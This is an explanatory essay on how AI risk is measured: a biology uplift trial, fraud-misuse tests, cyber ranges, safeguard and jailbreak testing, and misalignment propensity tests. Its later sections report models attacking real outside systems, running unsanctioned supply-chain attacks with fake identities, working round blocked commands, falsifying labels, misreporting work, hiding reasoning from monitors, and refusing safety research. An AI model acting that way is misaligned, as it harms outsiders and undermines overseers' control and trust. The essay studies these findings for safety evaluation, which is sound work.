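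An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the second group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

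Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no teacher. The five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could assemble anything dangerous. Three tasks formed the core sequence of steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

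Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. No individual task showed a significant difference either. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8 percent succeeding with models and 55.3 percent without.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than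 the main comparison.

The participants' records help explain the small effect. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how a skilled person does the work. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to them. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

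The trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also tested only novices. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills they lacked, so might get further with the same advice. METR's essay describes studies of expert teams as essential but much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

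Funding for the trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and from two private funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. No government paid for it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### How many people a trial needs

It is tempting to read 5.2 against 6.6 percent as proof that the models didn't help, but the trial was too small to show that. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is

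n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which gives a false alarm in 5 percent of trials if the model has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. To detect a rise from 6 to 12 percent, a trial needs

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353

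people in each group. That is about 700 in total, more than four times as many as took part.

With 75 people per group, the same approximation gives a power of about 25 percent. So if models doubled the success rate from 6 to 12 percent, about three out of four such trials would fail to detect it. Hong and colleagues, who used a one-sided test, put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36 percent. A rise from 6 to 12 percent would matter, because it would mean 60 more successes among 1,000 people who tried.

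The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. They expected 18.8 percent of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 percent with them, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. All of these predictions overestimated how well beginners would do, with or without AI, which is a reason for caution about studies in which experts grade untested plans.

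The trial is more informative about the difference than about the ratio. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to about 7 points higher. The 15-point gain the forecasters expected is therefore unlikely for these tasks, people and models, though a doubling from a low base remains possible. METR's essay can therefore reasonably call the result very informative and report that it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

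Researchers can learn more from a small trial by choosing tasks that people complete more often. To detect a doubling in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, they need only about 80 people per group. They can also count the intermediate steps participants complete, as Hong and colleagues did. With either method, they learn less about the hardest steps, which may be what stops most beginners from making a weapon.

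### Trials and the pace of new models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, eight months after their participants started work. By METR's count, companies launched four frontier models during the trial. The participants received two of the new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, but both are now several generations old. Developers usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so a trial this long can't inform the decision to release that model.

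METR's essay proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each with several models. Between trials, developers would test every new model with cheaper methods, and the trials would show how far to trust those methods. If governments needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out. It would need a steady supply of novices, because participants would no longer be novices after eight weeks in the laboratory.

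*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also raises the idea of deriving cheaper, repeatable tests from large trials. Researchers would look for a test whose scores rise and fall with people's success in the laboratory, then use it to predict the uplift from newer models. However, Zhang, Knight and colleagues' computer tasks would have predicted a large benefit from much the same generation of models that made little difference in the laboratory. Establishing a reliable test would take several trials with models of different ability, and researchers would have to recheck it whenever models improved in a way it didn't measure.

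According to METR's essay, people who can organise such trials are scarce, so money may not be the main obstacle. The essay also describes adding another model as straightforward once participants are in place. This is true of the logistics, but each extra model also needs enough participants of its own. With success rates as low as in this trial, comparing three models with the internet alone would take about 1,400 people.

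Late results are still useful if a company can act on them. It can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model whose weights are already public. According to METR's essay, a few months of higher risk is acceptable only if the release is reversible and misuse is unlikely. The essay also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the classifiers that block dangerous requests probably took months to develop.

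### Fraud and cybercrime

AISI has applied the idea of uplift to more common crimes, which do less harm per case but involve far more criminals. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much help 14 language models gave with romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. Each scenario had three versions: a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group.

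Each test was a conversation of twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the fraud to expanding it. The user either stated a criminal purpose or asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security presentation. An AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 for actionability and for information access. An actionability score of 2 meant generic information, and a 4 meant material ready for immediate use. An information access score of 2 meant no more than a basic web search would find, and a 4 meant detailed guidance that included help with problems.

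In 20,088 evaluations, 88.5 percent of answers scored 2 or lower on actionability, and 67.5 percent did on information access. Only 5.6 and 7.5 percent, respectively, scored 4 or higher. An innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access. Scores barely changed with the type of criminal or with instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards.

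The choice of model mattered most for actionability. The sample included two "uncensored" models, which are openly available models retrained to remove their safeguards. They produced ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of answers. One of them, a small Llama model far less capable than most of the other models, had the highest predicted actionability score. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk of misuse.

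That conclusion goes a little too far, because many of the low scores come from refusals. A fair test of capability would also need uncensored versions of the strongest models. The overall averages are reassuring partly because they include many models that refuse, but a criminal can choose one that doesn't.

The framework also doesn't measure uplift as a difference between two groups. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measured baseline for ordinary web search and relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find. They used fixed prompts, whereas a real criminal would respond to the model's answers, and they tested only text, although much of the reported fraud with AI involves synthetic images and video. The scores don't measure how much time a model saves, which may be the greater benefit to someone who writes to hundreds of potential victims.

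Mai and colleagues recommend that future work include comparisons with human performance. Researchers could have one group of volunteers prepare the same materials with a search engine and another with a model, and record the quality of the work and the time it took. Such a trial would probably be much faster and cheaper than one in a biology laboratory, because people prepare these frauds mostly on a computer.

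## Measuring cyberattack ability and the strength of safeguards

Tests of cyberattack ability don't need human participants, because an AI agent can carry out a whole attack on a computer network by itself. A biology trial needs people because a chatbot can't do laboratory work. Testers build a simulated network, connect the agent, give it an objective and let it run. A program checks whether the agent has obtained something that only a successful attacker could have, such as a hidden piece of text or an administrator's password. No expert has to grade the result, and testers can give the next model exactly the same test. A long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, whereas the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million.

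Such a test measures what a model can do alone, not uplift, which is how much it helps a person. A criminal who steers the agent past its mistakes might get further than either could alone. Automatic checks also need protection against cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

### Single skills and whole attacks

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the simplest kind of cyber test, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a piece of hidden text called the flag. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from tasks for technical people who know little about security to tasks for experts with at least ten years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

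A real attack combines many skills over hours or days. To test whether AI agents can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. McFadyen and colleagues describe how AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and records how far each run gets.

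Small failure rates compound over so many steps. A model that had a 95 percent chance of completing each step, independently of the others, would finish all 32 about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). Finishing 30 percent of the time would require about 96 percent per step, and finishing 60 percent of the time about 98 percent. The true figures will differ because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. But a slightly more reliable model can complete far more attacks, even if its scores on single skills barely change.

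Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token limits, uses both kinds of test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once but averaged 59 percent on scenarios that require a complete attack. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a narrow challenge counted as solved after a single success. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 27 percent on the complete-attack scenarios.

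### What ten attempts can prove

Before Mythos Preview, the best model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate doubled, but ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. For a share p of successes in n attempts, a standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range of the true success rate as

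[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval.

| Model | Runs completed | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83 percent |

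The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test compares the results directly. If both versions had the same true success rate, chance would divide the nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 percent of the time, so these two results don't prove that the model improved. AISI has other evidence that it did, because the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range about attacks on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

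More runs would help testers tell models apart. By the sample-size formula for the laboratory trial, testers need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. At $85 per run, that would cost about $3,400 per model, though the newest models may be more expensive. Testers can also compare the average number of steps completed, which gives more information from a few runs because it distinguishes a failure at step 3 from one at step 30, although an attacker who gets stuck at step 30 may still gain nothing.

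### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones is an easy target. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a route to the end. Nobody monitors the network, so the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

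*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an openly available set of ranges, reports that current agents' results vary greatly from run to run and that the agents leave warning signals on defended networks. A security team that noticed these signals could stop an attack early. A range that ignores detection might rank a fast, easily detected model above a slower one that would be more dangerous in practice.

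AISI's newest published range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, and even a small sample is enough to establish that difference. If Sol had made only three attempts, a split this clean between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would still occur by chance only about once in 455 times.

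Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, so success rate can't be used to rank them, but they differ in speed and cost. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

Some of AISI's simplifications made the attack easier. For technical reasons, AISI turned off Windows features that help protect login details, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Other simplifications probably made the attack harder, because the network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems, and the agents had no internet access.

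Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside, which would measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to cause damage afterwards.

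### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend, so it uses its single-skill tasks. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. With AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models:

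h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Over a year, horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

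The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because they are too easy to establish how long a task Mythos Preview can handle. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

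Human working time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. On another Irregular test, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges labelled easy, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones.

Other researchers have found similar rates of growth. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These checks are not fully independent, because Lyptus used METR's method and all three estimates rely on human working time.

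ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on AISI's research when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a point where it could build itself without human control. Doubling times for self-contained security tasks are weak evidence for that claim, but much better evidence that cyber defences need frequent review. If the faster trend continues, a government that reviews its defences once a year will find each time that models can handle tasks about six times as long as they could the year before.

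### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models. To measure the lag, AISI finds the older closed model that performs about as well as an open-weight one and compares their release dates. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on single-skill tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on The Last Ones. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

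The estimate applies only to the best open models, and even their lag varies more between tests than the headline figure suggests. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on single-skill tasks, but on The Last Ones range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model even then. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

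However, a 100-million-token run with V4-Pro cost only about $1.19, so an attacker could make roughly 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though retries don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

In July 2026, CAISI released a model assessment jointly with AISI, despite the earlier halt on publishing its assessments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which later released the weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

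The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks. The strongest models became able to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. An open model can therefore be a few months behind on one kind of task and still lack a skill that the strongest models have.

The lag matters to a public body because a company that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban accounts, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. AISI's test of a closed model with its safeguards off therefore also gives early warning of what people may be able to do some months later with an open-weight model and no safeguards.

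Haigh estimates the lag at four to six months and expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's in 2027. That is a reasonable planning assumption, but AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent large jumps. In the meantime, organisations can fix weaknesses and take vulnerable systems offline. Haigh advises them to patch within hours rather than days and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

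### Testing safeguards

To find out what a closed model's safeguards achieve, testers need results with the safeguards off and on. Tests with the safeguards off measure the model's ability. The safeguards hardly matter if the model can do little harm without them. If it can do a lot, the risk depends on how much effort it takes to get the same help from the protected version, which skilled testers have to find out by trying to get past the safeguards.

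OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help from a model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, so the share of requests that got through fell by a factor of almost five. This is probably a real improvement, but OpenAI chose the requests, and an average refusal rate doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to find a way through. It also doesn't distinguish a method that yields one answer from a method that works for an entire attack. The number of hours that experienced testers need to find each kind would be more informative.

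Tests of safeguards should include legitimate security questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score despite being useless to people who defend networks. OpenAI deals with the conflict between blocking misuse and helping defenders partly by making the model refuse more when an account looks risky. It also has people inside and outside the company search for weaknesses, and it repeats old tests to check that earlier jailbreaks don't work again.

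Even a successful jailbreak need not lead to harm, because the developer may notice and close the account. A rough estimate of the remaining risk multiplies several quantities:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share that the developer doesn't stop in time × success rate with the model's help

Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model, 10 percent get past its safeguards, the developer stops 80 percent of those in time, and half of the remaining attacks succeed. The result is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 successful attacks. Without safeguards or monitoring, there would be 500. The success rate depends on how quickly the victims detect an attack and respond, so a rate measured on a cyber range without defenders is likely to be too high for well-defended targets. But multiplying these rates may understate the risk, because the people who are best at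 getting past safeguards are probably also better than average at avoiding detection and carrying out attacks.

A developer can present its evidence for each of these quantities in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case for safeguards that May. Such a case needs regular updates because people find new jailbreaks and developers fix old ones.

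Open-weight models need a further test because users can retrain them. In October 2026, AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training might undo its effects. Testers who examine an open-weight model only as released may therefore overestimate how long its safeguards will last.

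## Measuring misalignment

GPT-6 Astra attacked Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, on AISI's instructions. In a different AISI test in September 2026, Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2 percent of runs without being told to. The first result is evidence of ability and the second of propensity. The rate alone doesn't show why the model attacks without instructions.

A developer can restrict access to a model with a dangerous ability. If the model also tends to use that ability without being asked, the developer has to retrain it or keep it away from real systems. Retraining it well is hard without knowing why it does this.

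### One transcript, four possible causes

Suppose an AI agent has to clear old data from a company's test server. The transcript, which records everything the agent read, wrote and did, shows that it deleted the live customer database and then reported that the job was finished.

The agent may have made an error, such as mixing up two similar server names. It may have misunderstood the job and thought it included the live database. The tester may have told it to play a reckless administrator, in which case it did as instructed. Or it may have pursued an aim that nobody gave it, such as destroying the evidence of an earlier mistake.

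One transcript can't settle which explanation is right, but the explanations make different predictions about altered versions of the scenario.

| Cause | Change that should stop the deletions |
|---|---|
| Error | Give the servers names that are hard to confuse |
| Misunderstanding | State that the live database is off limits |
| Instructed role-play | Remove the instruction |
| Unintended aim | Leave the agent no earlier mistake to hide |

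Anthropic had to distinguish between causes of this kind after Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Claude Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as a simulation, but kept going when Anthropic gave it stronger evidence that they were real.

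In all three transcripts, a model attacks an outsider. Only the Opus 4.7 case looks mainly like a misunderstanding about permission, and Anthropic considers even that attack reckless. In July 2026, the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

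### How to build a propensity test

A propensity test starts with a named behaviour that two people reading the same transcript would both recognise. "Deception" is too vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides deception in programming work into behaviours a grader can check, such as claiming to have completed actions or run tests when the model had not.

The tester then builds a scenario with an opportunity to misbehave and a clear limit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and planted a second flag in a nearby system that was not the assigned target. Reaching the second flag took substantial effort, so a model could hardly do it by accident. However, the limit was implicit, which leaves some room for misunderstanding.

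In another of OpenAI's tests, the limit is explicit because a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe and told the model under test not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. When the barrier was an access error or a content restriction in low-stakes office work, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs. A single figure for how often a model disregards limits would therefore mean very little.

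A fair scenario also gives the model an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's research model had no such option when its target machine shut down partway through the task, and it went on to attack neighbouring systems. When Anthropic reran the episode and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

To find out what drives a behaviour, the tester changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed. In April 2026, AISI published work on how environmental factors affect models, which aimed to explain when and why models act against their users' intentions. Apollo Research varied the prompt in a test where Astra had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data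 would do. If the explanation had made no difference, the chance of all 17 cases falling in the group without it would be about 1 in 130 million.

The explanation clearly had an effect, but the mention of harm may not have been the cause, since any extra text about accuracy might have made the model more careful. A third group of runs, with a reminder to be accurate but no mention of harm, would help to test this.

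Testers need many runs because a model's behaviour varies between them. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a handful of runs would probably have exposed the behaviour. At Astra's much lower rate, a test with 100 runs would have found nothing about 84 percent of the time. Testers also need many scenarios, because a peculiarity in one scenario can affect every repeat of it, even if there are a thousand.

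There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so another model grades them. People have to write the grading rules beforehand and check a sample of the results. The reasoning in a transcript can mislead a grader. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the attack because they accepted its claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between two versions of a scenario than in any single rate, since a badly calibrated grader affects both.

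Finally, the tester reads the model's reasoning or questions the model to check whether it understood the limit. Without this check, a high rate of violations may only reflect an unclear instruction.

### AISI's alignment tests

In November 2025, AISI published its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed cases of the models sabotaging AI safety research, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research. AISI updated its method in April 2026, still focusing on sabotage of safety research.

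In these tests, the model works as an assistant on safety research inside a simulated AI company. The testers check whether it tries to undermine the work, though nothing in its instructions invites sabotage. This matters because developers use models for safety research, and a model that corrupted it could hide its own faults or those of its successors. A refusal is much less dangerous, because researchers notice it and can do the work another way. OpenAI reports that AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals when it ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra.

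AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks gave a much more worrying result. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. AISI based the scenario on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. The model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be open by accident. Other language models simulated every website and tool, so the model couldn't reach a real system. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

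Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. According to the sample-size formula for the laboratory trial, about 40 runs per model are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol.

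The wording of the task had a large effect. In the runs OpenAI describes, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 (12 percent) when the task didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The 12 percent is well below the headline figure of 29.2 percent, so that figure probably depends on the version of the test.

This effect suggests that an unclear limit contributed to most of the attacks, but misunderstanding doesn't fully explain them. AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, and in all of them Astra's reasoning considered what was in scope, yet it still often attacked. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81 percent of cases, which the two older models never did, and in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The automated reply told it to use its best judgement,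 so going ahead could have been an honest mistake, although in some cases Astra had already noted that the reply was automated.

Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

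OpenAI presents Astra as better aligned than Sol, and most of the tests in its system card support this. In AISI's simulation, however, Sol ranks as better aligned than Astra.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted bait | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works round an access barrier in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
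| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is quoted in Transformer as not finding it "encouraging" that specific misaligned behaviours fell from high rates to almost zero in one generation. One possible concern is that training may remove the behaviours a developer already knows about and leave similar ones in place. OpenAI states that it built no training exercises to target the bait test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also warns that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result is good reason to take that warning seriously.

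### Automated auditing

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers now use one model to probe another. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A person writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. An auditor model turns this into a conversation, simulates the user and the software tools, and adapts to the tested model's answers. A judge model then scores the transcript, and people can read the worst cases. Bloom, a later tool from Anthropic, generates many scenarios from a description of one behaviour to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

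AISI ran its supply-chain simulations on an internal version of Petri, which let it repeat an elaborate scenario about 500 times per condition without endangering anyone. The main drawback is that a language model invents the websites and makes mistakes that the tested model can detect.

An auditor also mostly explores situations that somebody has thought of. Before release, Anthropic's audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of such severe misbehaviour. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, after learning what to look for, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Automated auditing is therefore much better at measuring known failures than at discovering new ones. AISI also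 describes discovering new failures as an urgent open problem.

Developers can rely less on imagined scenarios by building tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each write a new one, with a language model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 percent of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135 percent). However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

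To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI also showed a judge model the original record next to Astra's simulated one and asked it to identify the real one. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The rates found in the simulation are a better guide to ordinary work at OpenAI than the bait test, which deliberately uses the hardest problems, but they are less informative about outside customers, whose tasks differ. A rate of 0.063 percent would still mean about 6,300 serious cases in 10 million tasks.

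### Evidence about causes

A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete or biased record of its motives. During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated only about 1 percent of the results it received as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so during the task.

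Testers can also pause a recorded run and question the model, though its answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers, but in 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

Resampling relies less on the model's statements about itself. The tester edits one part of the record of a run, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it still misbehaves. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. A mistaken belief that the internet wasn't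 real therefore can't explain most of the behaviour.

The model gave up the original upload route only when told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model carries on partly because it has already started.

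Inspecting a model's internals can add evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 steps. In 44 of those steps, the description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the model had not written this. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the finding as inconclusive.

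Such tools will matter more if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. Outside testers rarely get access to activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors placed inside companies examine alignment throughout a model's life.

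### What zero bad outcomes can prove

Many propensity tests find nothing, and a simple calculation limits what testers can conclude from that. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, it gets through n independent runs without misbehaving with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

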